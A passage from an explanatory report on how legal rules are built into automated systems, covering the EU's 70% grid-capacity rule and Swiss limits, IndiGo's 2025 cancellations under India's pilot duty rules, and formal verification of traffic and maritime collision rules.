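The rule can force operators to offer capacity that does not physically exist. For example, a line with a maximum flow of 1,000 MW might carry 450 MW without any trade inside the region, including 100 MW from trade with other regions. A 100 MW safety margin leaves 450 MW for regional trade. Adding the 100 MW of outside trade gives 550 MW, 150 MW short of the required 700 MW. The operator therefore has to raise the capacity offered for regional trade to 600 MW. If the market uses all of it, the line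 will carry 1,050 MW, 50 MW above its maximum.

The operator can then either pay some power stations to produce more and others less (redispatch), or reduce the room for trade in a final security check before the market runs, called individual validation. According to the Core/CE Consultative Group's *Draft Minutes of Meeting* (2026), the 70% minimum applies to each element in each market period, and only this check can take an element below it, unless the operator has an exemption.

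The rule put pressure on Switzerland in two ways. When its neighbours have more capacity to trade with each other, more power may flow through the Swiss grid. The rule could also reduce how much Switzerland can import, depending on whether its neighbours may count trade with Switzerland towards their 70%.

Suppose that trade with Switzerland uses 150 MW of a German line with a capacity of 1,000 MW. If this counts toward the 700 MW that the German operator has to offer for trade, the operator has to offer another 550 MW to EU trade. If it doesn't count, the operator has to offer EU trade the full 700 MW, and one way to free the extra 150 MW is to lower the cap on trade with Switzerland. A technical agreement with the Core operators was therefore valuable to the Swiss even apart from any limits on their own lines. The Swiss electricity regulator ElCom reports in *Berücksichtigung des Schweizer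 Netzes in der Kapazitätsberechnung der EU mittels Übergangslösung* (2026) that the basis for counting Swiss flows remains unchanged under that agreement, and it expects no critical effect on import capacity for now.

### Seven years to add a constraint

The repair began in August 2020, when the operators in Central Western Europe, whose flow-based market preceded Core's, started using Swissgrid's own two-day-ahead forecasts of its grid. The Swiss models they had used before lacked up-to-date information for that stage. JAO's *[CWE Flow-Based Market Coupling] Usage Swiss D2CF models* (2020), a notice from the office that auctions cross-border capacity, explains that Swissgrid still could not take part in the coupling because there was no intergovernmental agreement. The forecasts made the estimated flows more accurate but did not add any limits.

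By then the grid operators of continental Europe had already committed, in a contract signed in April 2019, to finding a technical way to take the Swiss grid into account. That July the European Commission supported closer cooperation in a letter and set requirements for it. Negotiations started in 2020, and in 2021 a new article in the Core rules allowed cooperation with an operator outside the EU, provided that every Core regulator agreed.

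In autumn 2024, the regulators approved a contract for the operators to calculate capacity on Switzerland's borders with France, Germany and Austria together, and to check those borders jointly with the Core borders. The operators never put this into practice. ElCom explains that the EU side still had development work to do and was concentrating on merging Core with the Italy North region, which was planned for January 2028. The contract would probably have been in full effect for only a few months before the merger replaced it.

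A smaller interim solution took its place. JAO's *Confirmation of Core* (2026) set its start for business day 11 March 2026. Since then, Swissgrid has been able to add Swiss elements to the market's constraints during individual validation if it cannot keep its grid secure by other means.

### The conditions on the new right

The *Common Position Paper of the Core National Regulatory Authorities and ElCom* (2025) lists the conditions. Swissgrid must first consider all its own remedies, including expensive ones such as redispatch. It must also send the regulators a monthly report. Any Core operator or regulator can ask for a suspension if it gives reasons. The right expires at the end of 2026 unless the parties extend it.

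Swissgrid also has to leave at least 20% of an element's maximum flow for Core trade. This minimum can exceed the element's spare capacity, and the limit can then fail to prevent an overload. In the triangle, suppose the line into Switzerland has a maximum flow of 500 MW and 400 MW is already in use. The minimum is 100 MW, which equals the spare capacity, so Swissgrid can hold French–German trade to 300 MW. If the maximum is 1,000 MW and 900 MW is in use, the spare capacity is still 100 MW, but Swissgrid has to leave 200 MW. The optimiser can then accept 600 MW of trade, as it did without any Swiss limit.

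When capacity has to fall, Swissgrid divides the reduction between its own northern borders and the Core borders. It uses a price forecast to take less capacity from borders where prices are likely to differ more. Swissgrid needs the forecast because the optimiser cannot make this choice. Switzerland remains outside the coupling, and the optimiser takes total Swiss imports or exports as a fixed number.

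Suppose the forecast is that Switzerland will import 60 MW from France. These imports would use 40 MW of the line's capacity, leaving 60 MW for the French–German trade, which could then reach 180 MW. If Switzerland ends up importing nothing, 40 MW of capacity goes unused, although it could have supported another 120 MW of French–German trade. An optimiser that handled both trades together would not need to forecast the Swiss imports.

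The new right will probably change little on most days. In August 2025 the operators simulated 21 days. For each hour, they tested the Swiss grid against 20 possible patterns of Core trade and then applied Swissgrid's own remedies. According to the slides of the Core/CE Consultative Group (2026), Swissgrid would have needed to add a limit in 3% of cases, and in later simulations covering two months Swissgrid found no need for one. In the cases that required a limit, Core trade took up as much as 95% of the capacity of the overloaded Swiss elements. The operators' simulation did not cover how the limits would have changed trades or prices.

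By 17 March, six days after the start, Swissgrid had not added any limits. At that day's meeting, traders asked it to publish the relevant Swiss elements even when they were not limiting trade. They complained that they would otherwise discover a problem only at 10.30 in the morning. The operators agreed to consider this and planned to present their monitoring in October.

### What the missing limits cost

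As its main evidence in the case for an electricity agreement, Swissgrid reports that the redispatch it has to order rose from 17,180 megawatt-hours in 2014 to 552,069 in 2024, about 32 times as much. The 2024 volume is still less than 1% of the electricity Switzerland uses in a year. Swissgrid calls its poor integration into European processes "a major reason" for the interventions, so there may be others.

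Redispatch costs within Switzerland fell from 44.0 million francs in 2024 to 7.1 million in 2025, according to Swissgrid's *Procurement costs*, before Swissgrid gained the power to add limits. In its annual report, Swissgrid attributes the drop to better maintenance planning and methods that adjust a line's capacity to current conditions. The drop weakens Swissgrid's prediction that the volume of redispatch will keep rising without an agreement, although one good year does not refute it.

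Redispatch costs also leave out what Switzerland loses when its borders have less capacity. ElCom (2026) cites the outage of the Gösgen nuclear power plant in the winter of 2025/26 as an example of how much the country depends on imports. Swissgrid and each neighbouring operator still calculate the capacity of their shared border separately, and the lower figure applies. ElCom also recommends keeping reserve power stations as insurance, with at least 500 MW in 2030 and between 700 and 1,400 MW in 2035. A larger reserve might be necessary if import capacity became very tight.

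### Market access and grid security

The EU has a reasonable case for making full access to its market conditional on an agreement. Its 2015 regulation on cross-border capacity opens the coupling to Switzerland only if Swiss law adopts the main EU electricity rules and the two sides have an intergovernmental agreement. EU countries have to open their retail markets and meet the 70% rule, whereas Swiss customers who use less than 100,000 kilowatt-hours a year, including almost all households, cannot choose their supplier. If Switzerland could trade on equal terms without these duties, EU countries might question why they have to accept them.

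Exclusion from trading costs both sides money. After the last coupled auctions between Switzerland and Italy ended in September 2021, traders had to buy cross-border capacity separately from power and estimate its value in advance. EPEX SPOT called the exclusion of Swiss hydropower "a purely political blockade". It runs the exchange and would probably gain from more coupled trade, but it is right that the exclusion is inefficient.

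The case for excluding Swiss grid limits is much weaker. A limit on an overloaded line gives Switzerland no trading privilege, and a blackout there could spread to the EU. The EU could fairly reply that a limit can harm others, since the one in the triangle cuts French–German trade from 600 MW to 300 MW. An operator that can add limits freely can ration trade between other countries, perhaps to keep more capacity for its own country. But the interim solution shows that the parties can address this concern through evidence, reporting and a duty to use other remedies first, without requiring Switzerland to open its retail market.

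Swissgrid objects that such a contract is fragile. It had to be renewed every year with the consent of all the regulators, and it is easier to abandon than a state treaty would be. Swissgrid warned in 2024 that the other parties could withdraw at any time for political reasons.

The procedure for resolving a deadlock also puts Switzerland at a disadvantage. According to a notice on Mondo Visione, a financial news site, a proposed change to the Core method went to ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, on 30 March 2026 because the EU's national regulators could not agree on it. If the regulators cannot agree on cooperation with Switzerland, however, the Core rules forbid that cooperation. A single regulator can therefore keep a Swiss limit out of the optimiser, even if every engineer involved considers the limit correct. The rules do not require unanimity for a country that has an electricity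 agreement with the EU.

### The vote in Bern

Switzerland and the EU have negotiated such an agreement as part of a wider package. The European Parliament approved the package in November 2026 with 584 votes in favour, according to Le News' *European Parliament approves new deal with Switzerland* (2026). But on 7 December, the upper house of the Swiss parliament rejected the electricity agreement by 21 votes to 19, with five abstentions.

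Corriere del Ticino's *Il Consiglio degli Stati boccia l'accordo con l'UE sull'elettricità* (2026) reports that the Council of States rejected the electricity agreement with the EU after a debate of six and a half hours. Supporters argued that the agreement would secure imports in winter and that without it Switzerland would suffer the effects of European decisions but have no say in them. Opponents agreed that the matter was important but thought the agreement offered too few guarantees. The agreement would also let every customer choose a supplier, which would end the local monopolies that now supply households.

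The lower house votes next. If it also rejects the agreement, the agreement fails. If it approves the agreement, the upper house votes again, and a second rejection there would be final.

Swiss limits could remain in the optimiser even after a rejection. Under the plan for the merged region, operators will include Swiss elements from the start of the capacity calculation in January 2028, although Switzerland will still be outside the coupling. They will then derive fixed caps for the Swiss borders from the result. Tests are due to run throughout 2027, and ElCom expects them to provide the first reliable estimates of the effect on Swiss imports.

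The vote matters more for the size of those imports and for Switzerland's legal position. Swissgrid (2025) maintains that without the agreement and full integration, border capacities cannot rise above their historical maximums, which the neighbouring operators mostly set.

### Britain: a treaty without a method

Great Britain left the European day-ahead coupling when the Brexit transition ended in December 2020. Unlike Switzerland, it had an agreement, the EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which required both sides to have their grid operators develop a new method called multi-region loose volume coupling, with a target date of April 2022.

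The method would first have calculated how much power should flow through the cables between Britain and its neighbours, using orders from both sides. Each market would then have set its own prices with those flows fixed. The method was "loose" because the first calculation would have covered only the markets next to Britain and relied on forecasts for the rest of Europe. Nobody had tried this on such a scale, and the deadline passed without a working system.

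In May 2025 Britain and the EU agreed to explore a different solution, British participation in the EU's own electricity market, and in December they agreed to negotiate on it. Britain would then return to software that already exists, but it would face the same question that divides the Swiss parliament of how much EU law to accept in return.

The delay has been less dangerous for Britain than it could have been for Switzerland. Britain's links to the continent are undersea direct-current cables, and operators can set the flow on each one, so power traded between France and Germany does not flow through Britain and overload its lines. Poor coupling still costs Britain and its neighbours money when power flows the wrong way or a cable is partly unused.

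## Changing the rules of a running system: IndiGo's crew rosters

Simulations suggested that Switzerland's new limits would rarely change the European market's plan. New limits on Indian pilots' working hours had a much larger effect. In December 2025 IndiGo, India's largest airline, could not find enough crew for its timetable and cancelled 2,507 flights in three days. India's regulator had announced the limits almost two years earlier.

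### From flights to named pilots

Once an airline has a timetable, it usually plans its crews in two steps. In crew pairing, software joins flights into sequences that one crew could fly, normally starting and ending at the crew's home base. Let x be 1 if the airline uses a sequence and 0 if it does not. The optimiser minimises the total cost of the sequences in use, with one constraint for each flight:

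sum of x over all sequences that contain the flight = 1

Every flight then has exactly one crew. In the second step, rostering, software assigns the sequences to named pilots. According to an interview in The Core, an Indian business news site, planners enter training and leave first, then match the remaining pilots to the flights. They can therefore see before the month begins which flights still lack a pilot.

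Duty-time law applies at both steps. Limits on a single duty restrict which sequences the pairing software may consider, so an unlawful sequence never enters the equations. Limits that span several days apply in rostering, because they depend on what each pilot has already flown. *Duty Period, Flight Duty Period, Flight Time Limitations and Prescribed Rest Periods*, an undated draft of the new rules by India's regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), contains both kinds. Its multi-day limits include caps on a pilot's flying time of 35 hours in 7 days and 1,000 hours in 365 days.

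### Two landings instead of six

The DGCA announced the changes in a statement on 9 January 2024 (Aviation & Defence Universe, *Airline operators to comply with revised regulations by 1st June 2024*, 2024). Weekly rest rose from 36 to 48 hours. Night was now defined as midnight to 6 a.m. instead of midnight to 5 a.m. A crew on night duty could make at most two landings, down from six, and fly for at most 8 hours within a duty of at most 10.

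Some news reports misstated the landing limit. *Chaos as Indian airline IndiGo flights severely disrupted* (Taha, 2025) described it as two night landings per week, but in the DGCA's draft it applies to each duty. Suppose an airline has 60 landings every night and each crew of a captain and a first officer works four nights a week.

| Minimum number of crews | Six landings per duty | Two landings per duty | Two landings per week |
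|---|---|---|---|
| To cover one night | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| To cover every night of the week | 18 | 53 | 210 |

The real change triples the number of crews on duty each night, from 10 to 30. Changing the software's settings cannot reduce that number, because a crew limited to two landings cannot cover three flights. If a programmer encoded the weekly version by mistake, the airline would appear to need about four times as many crews as it did.

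The number of crews needed would triple only in the extreme case, because on longer routes a crew reaches its limit on flying hours before it makes six landings. If crews had previously averaged three landings a night, the number needed would rise only from 20 to 30. Sam reports in *DGCA Extends Pilot Rest Rule Deadline To March 2027* that airlines estimate the new rules as a whole could require about 25% more pilots.

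The extra hour of night can affect a whole duty, because the draft counts any duty that overlaps the night as a night duty. Under the old definition, a crew that reported at 5.15 a.m. and made four short flights by early afternoon was on a day duty. Under the new one, the 45 minutes of overlap limit the crew to two landings, so the airline needs a second crew for the other two flights.

### Why a running airline has fewer choices

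An airline that designs its timetable under the new rules can choose its flights and its number of pilots together, but an airline already in operation set both under the old rules.

Suppose each of the 60 night flights earns 100 before crew costs and a crew costs 120 a night. Before the rule, the airline needed 10 crews and earned 6,000 − 1,200 = 4,800 a night. If it has time to hire 20 more crews, it still flies all 60 flights and earns 6,000 − 3,600 = 2,400. If the rule takes effect before it has hired anyone, its 10 crews can cover only 20 flights, and it earns 2,000 − 1,200 = 800. The rule therefore costs the airline 2,400 a night if it has time to hire and 4,000 if it doesn't, before any refunds.

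Airlines sell tickets months ahead, and hiring is slow because pilots need training. Other systems, such as those that book crew hotels and arrange transport, use the roster, so a late change to one duty can require changes in several places.

A tight roster makes the transition even harder. The draft lets an airline extend a duty by up to two hours after an unforeseen event, but by no more than eight hours in total over 28 days. Each extension adds four hours to the crew's next rest period, so a crew that finishes late tonight may be unavailable for its first flight tomorrow. If the airline has no spare crew, it has to delay or cancel that flight, which may leave another crew and aircraft in the wrong city.

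The new landing limit added another way for delays to spread. Suppose a crew is due to make its fourth landing of the evening at 11.40 p.m. and is running half an hour late. Under the draft's wording, the duty would extend into the night, when four landings would exceed the limit, so another crew would have to fly the last leg.

### Nearly 22 months of notice

The DGCA first told airlines to comply by 1 June 2024. Airlines asked for more time because they were short of staff, according to Scroll's *DGCA fines IndiGo Rs 22.2 crore for December flight disruptions*. The revised rules of 26 March 2024 let each airline stay on the 2019 rules until the DGCA approved its new duty scheme, as the Ministry of Civil Aviation explained to parliament. The June deadline was therefore no longer binding.

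The rules eventually took effect in two phases, on 1 July and 1 November 2025. The first phase included the longer weekly rest. The second, which included the limits on night flying, brought in the remaining seven provisions, according to Punekar News' *India to Enforce Relaxed Pilot Duty Time Rules from November 1* (2025).

Just before the second phase, the DGCA relaxed it for all airlines. For six months, a crew could make three landings if its duty overlapped the night only up to 1.55 a.m. or only from 5 to 6 a.m. In return, the airline had to give the crew a rest twice as long as the duty. Vashisht (2025), in *DGCA To Ease Pilot Duty Time Rules From November 1*, reports that airlines had raised problems with airport opening hours and the early sunrise in north-eastern India. According to Business Standard, the Federation of Indian Pilots accused the DGCA of breaking an undertaking to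 the Delhi High Court.

IndiGo therefore had nearly 22 months' notice and a milder rule than the original. The civil aviation minister told parliament that the airline had assured the government of full compliance and readiness for the winter timetable (Naidu, in *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo*).

### December 2025

Between 3 and 5 December, IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, affecting more than 300,000 passengers. It normally operated about 2,300 flights a day, so it cancelled roughly 36% of its flights over the three days. On 5 December, it operated only 706.

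IndiGo at first blamed minor technology glitches, the winter timetable, bad weather, congestion and the new duty rules, and said their combined effect "was not feasible to be anticipated". But The New Indian reports that in meetings with the DGCA, the airline admitted it had failed to anticipate the full effect of the second phase, and that its crew planning and rostering systems were inadequate.

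On 5 December the DGCA exempted IndiGo's Airbus A320 fleet from two paragraphs of the rules until 10 February 2026. Outlook India's *IndiGo Gets Breathing Room* reports that night was again defined as ending at 5 a.m. and that crews could again make up to six landings. The DGCA also withdrew a clause that had stopped airlines from counting a pilot's leave as weekly rest.

In the example, these changes cut the minimum from 30 crews a night back to 10 without adding any pilots. IndiGo was operating more than 1,800 flights a day by the time the minister spoke to parliament. The exemption probably helped, though an airline can also recover by cancelling enough flights to get its crews and aircraft back into position. The exemption also allowed pilots to make six landings again during the hours when, as the DGCA itself had argued, alertness is lowest.

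The DGCA reviewed the exemption every 15 days. As conditions, it required IndiGo to send fortnightly reports and to submit a plan for full compliance within 30 days. It also stationed two inspectors at the airline's control centre from 6 to 30 December, according to The Pioneer's *IndiGo has adequate pilots after February 10*.

### Outer limits used as targets

A four-member panel investigated. Its report is confidential, but the DGCA published the main conclusions on 17 January 2026. Joy's *DGCA slaps Rs 22.20 crore fine on IndiGo over December flight disruptions* gives the fullest account. The panel blamed "over-optimisation of operations", poor preparation for the new rules, deficient software support, and weaknesses in management structure and operational control.

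The panel used "over-optimisation" to mean that IndiGo had focused on getting the most use out of its crews, aircraft and network, and had left little margin in its rosters. The airline planned long duties with minimal time to recover from delays. It relied increasingly on deadheading, in which pilots travel as passengers to reach their next flight, and on tail swaps, or changes of aircraft between flights.

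An optimiser tends to produce such a roster when its objective rewards only utilisation. A pilot on standby adds cost and covers no flight in the plan, so the software will schedule standby pilots only if someone sets a minimum number or includes the expected cost of cancellations in the objective. It may also plan duties up to the legal maximum unless it is set to leave a margin.

Indian law requires airlines to plan rosters below the maximum. In the DGCA's draft, the figures are "outer limits" and every roster must include an "adequate buffer margin". Airlines must also balance commercial needs against crews' ability to work effectively. Two of the six breaches for which the DGCA fined IndiGo closely match this wording. The duty to keep a margin has no number attached, so an engineer who copied every number from the rules into the software would still have left it out.

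The fine was 222 million rupees (22.2 crore). Six one-time penalties of 3 million rupees account for 18 million, and a daily penalty of 3 million for 68 days of continued non-compliance accounts for the other 204 million. News On AIR's *DGCA imposes over Rs 22 crore fine on IndiGo Airlines* (2026) gives the period as 5 December to 10 February, which is 68 days counting both ends.

These are also the dates of the exemption. The DGCA was charging IndiGo for departures from the rules that it had permitted, and 24 of the days it charged for were still to come when it announced the fine. In effect, it had turned a hard limit into a soft one with a fixed price per day, although IndiGo learned the price only afterwards. By the time of the minister's statement, IndiGo had already refunded more than 7.5 billion rupees for the cancellations, over 30 times the fine.

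### How much was the software to blame?

A small shortage of captains was part of the problem. IndiGo told the DGCA that it had enough first officers but was 65 captains short for its A320 fleet, about 3% of the 2,280 Airbus captains it later said it needed. Mathrubhumi, citing the Hindustan Times, puts IndiGo's crew buffer in December at zero. The lack of a reserve explains how such a small shortage could lead to the loss of 36% of flights, because each uncovered flight can disrupt several others.

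A government review even found a surplus of pilots. According to Tripathi, a journalist at the Hindustan Times, IndiGo employed 4,575 pilots for 307 Airbus aircraft in November, 891 more than a benchmark of six crews per aircraft would require. But the benchmark is a weak test because it ignores how many flights an airline operates at night, and a total for all pilots can hide a shortage of captains.

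IndiGo's timetable was probably too large for the number of pilots it had. Business Today's *Inside IndiGo’s FY26 hiring gap* (2026) reports that the airline added 18,000 flights but only 330 pilots in the financial year to March 2026. During the crisis, the DGCA cut IndiGo's winter timetable by 10%. In January IndiGo reported 2,400 Airbus captains and 2,240 first officers, which it considered enough to comply in full from February. If the January and November counts are comparable, it had only 65 more pilots than in November. IndiGo therefore seems to have met the rules mainly by flying less and planning differently.

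The DGCA shares responsibility for the size of the timetable because it had let IndiGo increase its winter flights by about 10%, apparently without assessing whether the airline could comply with the new rules. Scroll reports that the regulator opened an internal inquiry into this on the ministry's instructions.

Other airlines faced the same rules and did not cancel flights on this scale. This suggests the rules alone did not cause the collapse, though IndiGo carried about 60% of domestic traffic, and its rivals may have had fewer night flights per pilot.

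The software's role is the hardest to establish, because the DGCA has not published which programs were deficient or how. There are at least two possibilities. If the rostering software did not apply the new limits properly, it would have produced unlawful duties that staff would have discovered late. The draft requires a computerised check of each pilot's hours and rest before every flight, so some of these duties would have failed that check on the day. If the software did apply the limits, it should have shown the uncovered flights in advance, and managers either did not act or acted too late.

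In either case, the optimiser was not the main cause. It could not supply captains, and it did not choose the timetable or the objective. It probably made the airline more fragile by using up margins that planners had not set as constraints. Most of the responsibility lies with the managers who set the timetable and objective and promised compliance, and some with the regulator that accepted the promise.

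### Testing the new rules on old timetables

A trial run could have exposed the problem while there was still time to hire. The airline would take a past timetable and its actual list of pilots, replace the old limits with the new ones, and run the rostering software without putting the resulting roster into operation. In the example with 10 crews and 60 landings, the software would leave 40 flights uncovered. Planners could then add crews until every flight was covered, and repeat the trial with the timetable they intended to sell.

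The necessary data existed. The draft requires airlines to keep duty records for 18 months, and the DGCA had analysed many past rosters before writing the rules.

The ordinary monthly roster also shows uncovered flights, but only a few weeks ahead. That leaves enough time to cancel flights in an orderly way, but not to train captains. To be useful for hiring, the trial has to happen before the airline commits to a timetable.

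A trial also has to include bad days. On an average day, it might have shown IndiGo to be a few per cent short, which managers could have dismissed. Replaying the delays of a foggy week would have shown how far a small shortage spreads. The result also depends on encoding the rules correctly, since a trial with the weekly version of the landing limit would have greatly overestimated the number of crews needed.

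The evidence that such trials work is mostly indirect. The Tennessee Valley Authority ran its dam optimiser alongside the older method for about two years before relying on it, and the European grid operators simulated the Swiss limits before allowing them. Neither case shows what would have happened without the test. The closest evidence from IndiGo is its January 2026 comparison of the number of pilots it had with the number the full rules required. The exemption ended on schedule, and the airline had to comply in full from 11 February, as News On AIR's *DGCA says temporary FDTL exemptions granted to IndiGo concludes* (2026) reported. But the comparison was a headcount for a smaller timetable, made under close supervision, so it is weak evidence for trial runs in general.

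### Reforms and repeated extensions

The DGCA also required IndiGo to provide a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, which the regulator releases in stages as it verifies reforms. The two largest shares are 150 million each, one for crew planning and fatigue management and the other for upgrades to digital systems. The remaining 200 million depends on leadership and board oversight. The regulator ordered IndiGo to remove the head of its operations control centre from that role, and the chief executive, Pieter Elbers, later left. The Week's *20 years of IndiGo* (2026) reports that the airline appointed Willie Walsh, a former head of the airline association IATA, as his successor.

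According to Mathrubhumi, IndiGo had raised its crew buffer to around 3% by February. With 2,400 captains, that is about 72 captains, slightly more than the number it lacked in December.

IndiGo's account of the crisis has also changed. In July 2026 its managing director, Rahul Bhatia, criticised the rules themselves. Free Press Journal's *IndiGo MD Rahul Bhatia Calls For Review Of Pilot Duty Rules* quotes him as saying that they reduce cockpit productivity and make Indian aviation "uncompetitive". He wants rules closer to those of other countries. The Airline Pilots' Association of India replied that the current limits are a minimum for safety. The rules may be too strict, but that would not explain why IndiGo promised to meet them.

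In software, an exemption can be as simple as changing two numbers, here the hour at which night ends and the limit on landings. If engineers store an expiry date with each number, the original limits return automatically; otherwise, the exemption stays in force until somebody remembers to remove it.

Regulators can also postpone a deadline repeatedly. IndiGo's own exemption lasted only until February, but the DGCA has extended the milder rule for all airlines three times. The latest extension, in October 2026, runs until 31 March 2027. Airlines asked for relief because of fuel prices, longer routes around closed airspace and the cost of extra crew. In September the Federation of Indian Pilots complained that temporary exemptions had become "prolonged operational practices", according to *Pilots’ body urges DGCA to strictly enforce flight duty hours* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Pilots'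 groups also want the DGCA to restore the weekly-rest provisions.

Hindustan Times' *No easing of pilot duty rules from March* (2026) reported that the DGCA has indicated it will not ease the rules further after March. After three extensions, airlines may doubt this and put off hiring. If all 60 landings in the example fell within the relaxed hours, 20 crews a night would be enough under the milder rule. An airline that hired only those 20 would be 10 crews short when the full rule returned.

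## Checking that an automated system obeys the law

Verification means showing that a system satisfies a formal rule, while validation means showing that the rule matches what the law requires. Suppose an airline's engineers enter India's new limit of two night landings but fail to move the end of the night from 5 a.m. to 6 a.m. Their rostering software could pass verification and still produce unlawful rosters, because the rule it satisfies does not match the law.

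Verification can be pure calculation, because both the system and the rule have a mathematical form. Validation requires someone who knows the law to compare it with the formula, because legislators write in ordinary language. That person can, for example, try the formula on cases like the three food labels.

### A school-bus rule in symbols

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a hinged sign on its side. A driver facing the bus must stop and stay stopped until the arm goes back in. This duty depends on the order of events, so engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false conditions:

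- G p means that p is true at every moment from now on.
- F p means that p is true at some moment from now on. With a time limit, F[0,5] p means that p is true at some moment in the next five seconds.
- p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true.

Let "meets" be true at the moment a car first faces a school bus with its arm out, "stopped" when the car's speed is zero, and "withdrawn" when the arm is back in. If the car has five seconds to stop, the rule is:

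G (meets → F[0,5] (stopped U withdrawn))

In words, whenever a car meets such a bus, it must come to a stop within five seconds and stay there until the bus withdraws its arm. An engineer in a hurry might write a shorter version:

G (meets → F[0,5] stopped)

The table tests both formulas on three cars that meet a bus whose arm stays out for 20 seconds.

| Behaviour of the car | Short formula | Full formula | Law |
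|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after 3 seconds and waits for the arm | Satisfied | Satisfied | Obeyed |
| Stops after 3 seconds, drives on after 6 | Satisfied | Violated | Broken |
| Drives past, stops beyond the bus after 4 seconds and waits | Satisfied | Satisfied | Broken |

A correct proof that a car satisfies the short formula doesn't rule out the car driving past a bus while children cross the road. The full formula forbids a stopped car from moving off before the arm is withdrawn, but it doesn't require the car to stop before reaching the bus. It also fails if the arm jams, because the standard definition of "until" requires the second condition to come true eventually. A car waiting for a jammed arm would therefore violate the formula however long it waited. A lawyer could find the fault in the table's last row without being able to read the symbols.

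Some versions of temporal logic also measure by how much a system satisfies or violates a rule. If a ship must always stay at least 500 metres from another and the distances on a voyage are 620, 540 and 510 metres, its margin is 10 metres, the smallest distance minus the limit. A negative margin means a violation. Engineers can use the margin to find near misses or to search for situations in which a system fails.

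### Proof before deployment

To prove that a car obeys the full formula, engineers first write equations for how the car moves and how its software responds. They then describe everything the surroundings might do, such as a bus extending its stop arm at any moment. Finally, they show that no combination of the car's behaviour and these events violates the formula.

Suppose the car travels at up to 35 miles an hour (15.6 metres a second), detects the arm within half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It then stops within 4.4 seconds, which proves that it meets the five-second limit at every permitted speed. On a wet road where it can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, stopping from full speed takes 5.7 seconds. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover this case because it assumes the higher braking rate.

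The half-second is an assumption about the sensors, and probably the weakest part of the argument. Cars usually recognise objects with neural networks. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of automated driving, describes how small changes to an image can make such a network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Exact verification of systems that combine neural networks with logical rules can take impractically long as the systems grow, so researchers use approximations, which may fail to prove that a system satisfies a rule even when it does.

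Proofs have worked well for narrower questions. The survey cites researchers who formalised several traffic rules in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument, and verified rules such as keeping a safe distance. The main drawback is the expert labour required, and engineers may have to repeat part of the work with every software release.

### Filters and logs

A runtime filter predicts the consequences of each action the planning software proposes, and replaces any action that would break the formal rule with a permitted one. For example, if the planner proposes moving off while the car is waiting at a school bus, the filter keeps the car still. The output check that raised the dam's first release from 0 to 30 works in a similar way.

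*Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) distinguishes this replacement of actions from two related designs. Projection changes a forbidden action into a similar permitted one. Masking removes the forbidden actions before the controller chooses, as in the factory heating network where a mask kept a power unit running for three hours.

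Engineers can use a filter without proving anything about the planner, which can be a neural network that nobody fully understands. But the filter needs accurate data on the current situation, and it has to predict what will happen next and always have a permitted action available. If the sensors miss the stop arm, the filter will let the car go. The filter also adds computation to every step and can stop the system from doing its job.

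In a log audit, the system records its positions, speeds and observations, and a program later checks whether the recording satisfies the formula that encodes the law. This takes less work than a proof and covers real traffic instead of a model of it, but it finds a violation only after people have been exposed to the danger.

Errors in the recorded data also carry over into the audit. If a car fails to detect the stop arm, its log shows no bus encounter, so the formula has nothing to apply to and counts as satisfied. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. It can make compliance look much better than it is even when the data are accurate. If 10 of 1,000 trips include a school bus and the car breaks the rule in 5 of those 10, the formula holds on 99.5% of trips but in only half of the encounters. An auditor therefore needs the number of encounters, and preferably an independent record such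 as video from the bus.

### The collision rules at sea

Ships are a good test of these methods because a treaty, the 1972 Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGS), sets their traffic rules. When two power-driven ships are on course to collide while crossing or overtaking, one, the give-way vessel, must change course clearly enough for the other to notice. The other, the stand-on vessel, must keep its course and speed. If they meet head-on, both must turn right.

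Krasowski and Althoff wrote these duties in temporal logic. With their time limits in seconds, the rule for a ship that has to give way at a crossing is roughly:

G (crossing → (F[0,130] turn) and (F[60,200] clear))

When a crossing encounter begins and is expected to last at least a minute, the ship must complete a clear turn, defined as at least 20 degrees, within 130 seconds. It must also be off the collision course at some point between 60 and 200 seconds after the encounter begins. The treaty gives none of these numbers, so the researchers chose and tuned them by hand. Their proofs apply to the rules with those numbers, and whether a court would accept 20 degrees as clear enough is a question of validation.

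They then used a mask to restrict a controller that learns by reinforcement learning. For a ship that must give way, the software goes through these steps:

1. Identify the type of encounter and the direction in which the ship should turn.
2. Simulate the possible turns, assuming that the other ship keeps its course and speed.
3. Discard any turn that brings the ships too close or leaves them on a collision course.
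4. Let the learned controller choose among the turns that remain.

A stand-on ship may only continue as before. An emergency controller takes over if the other ship could physically reach the stand-on ship's path within three minutes, and this rule takes priority over the others.

### What the ship tests found

Krasowski and Althoff generated 2,000 dangerous encounters by computer and kept 30% for testing. They trained ten copies of each type of controller. One type learned only from rewards for reaching its destination and penalties for things like collisions, and another was also rewarded for following the COLREGS.

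| Controller | Reached destination | Collided | Violations per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for following the rules | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Reward for following the rules | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Same reward, filter added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Same reward, filter used from the start | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

The reward made little difference to compliance. The violation count of 2.24 overstates the number of separate offences, because the researchers counted every ten-second step in which a stand-on ship strayed from its course. But a collision in almost 3% of trips is hard to excuse, even in encounters designed to be dangerous.

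The filter and the scoring use the same formulas, so the zero violations mainly confirm that the software works as designed. The absence of collisions is stronger evidence, since the formulas don't guarantee it.

Adding the filter after training roughly halved the share of ships that reached their destination. The researchers think the restrictions put the controller in situations that were rare in training. Anyone who uses a filter to add a new law to a learned controller could see a similar drop in performance, and may have to retrain the controller.

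The filter reduced the share of completed trips much less in 49 real encounters, which the researchers found in a month of ship-tracking data from the American coast. The rule-rewarded controller reached its destination in 84.7% of trips without the filter and 82.4% with it. It committed 0.82 violations per trip and collided in 0.41% of trips (about two of 490) without the filter, and had no violations or collisions with it.

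### Rules the formulas leave out

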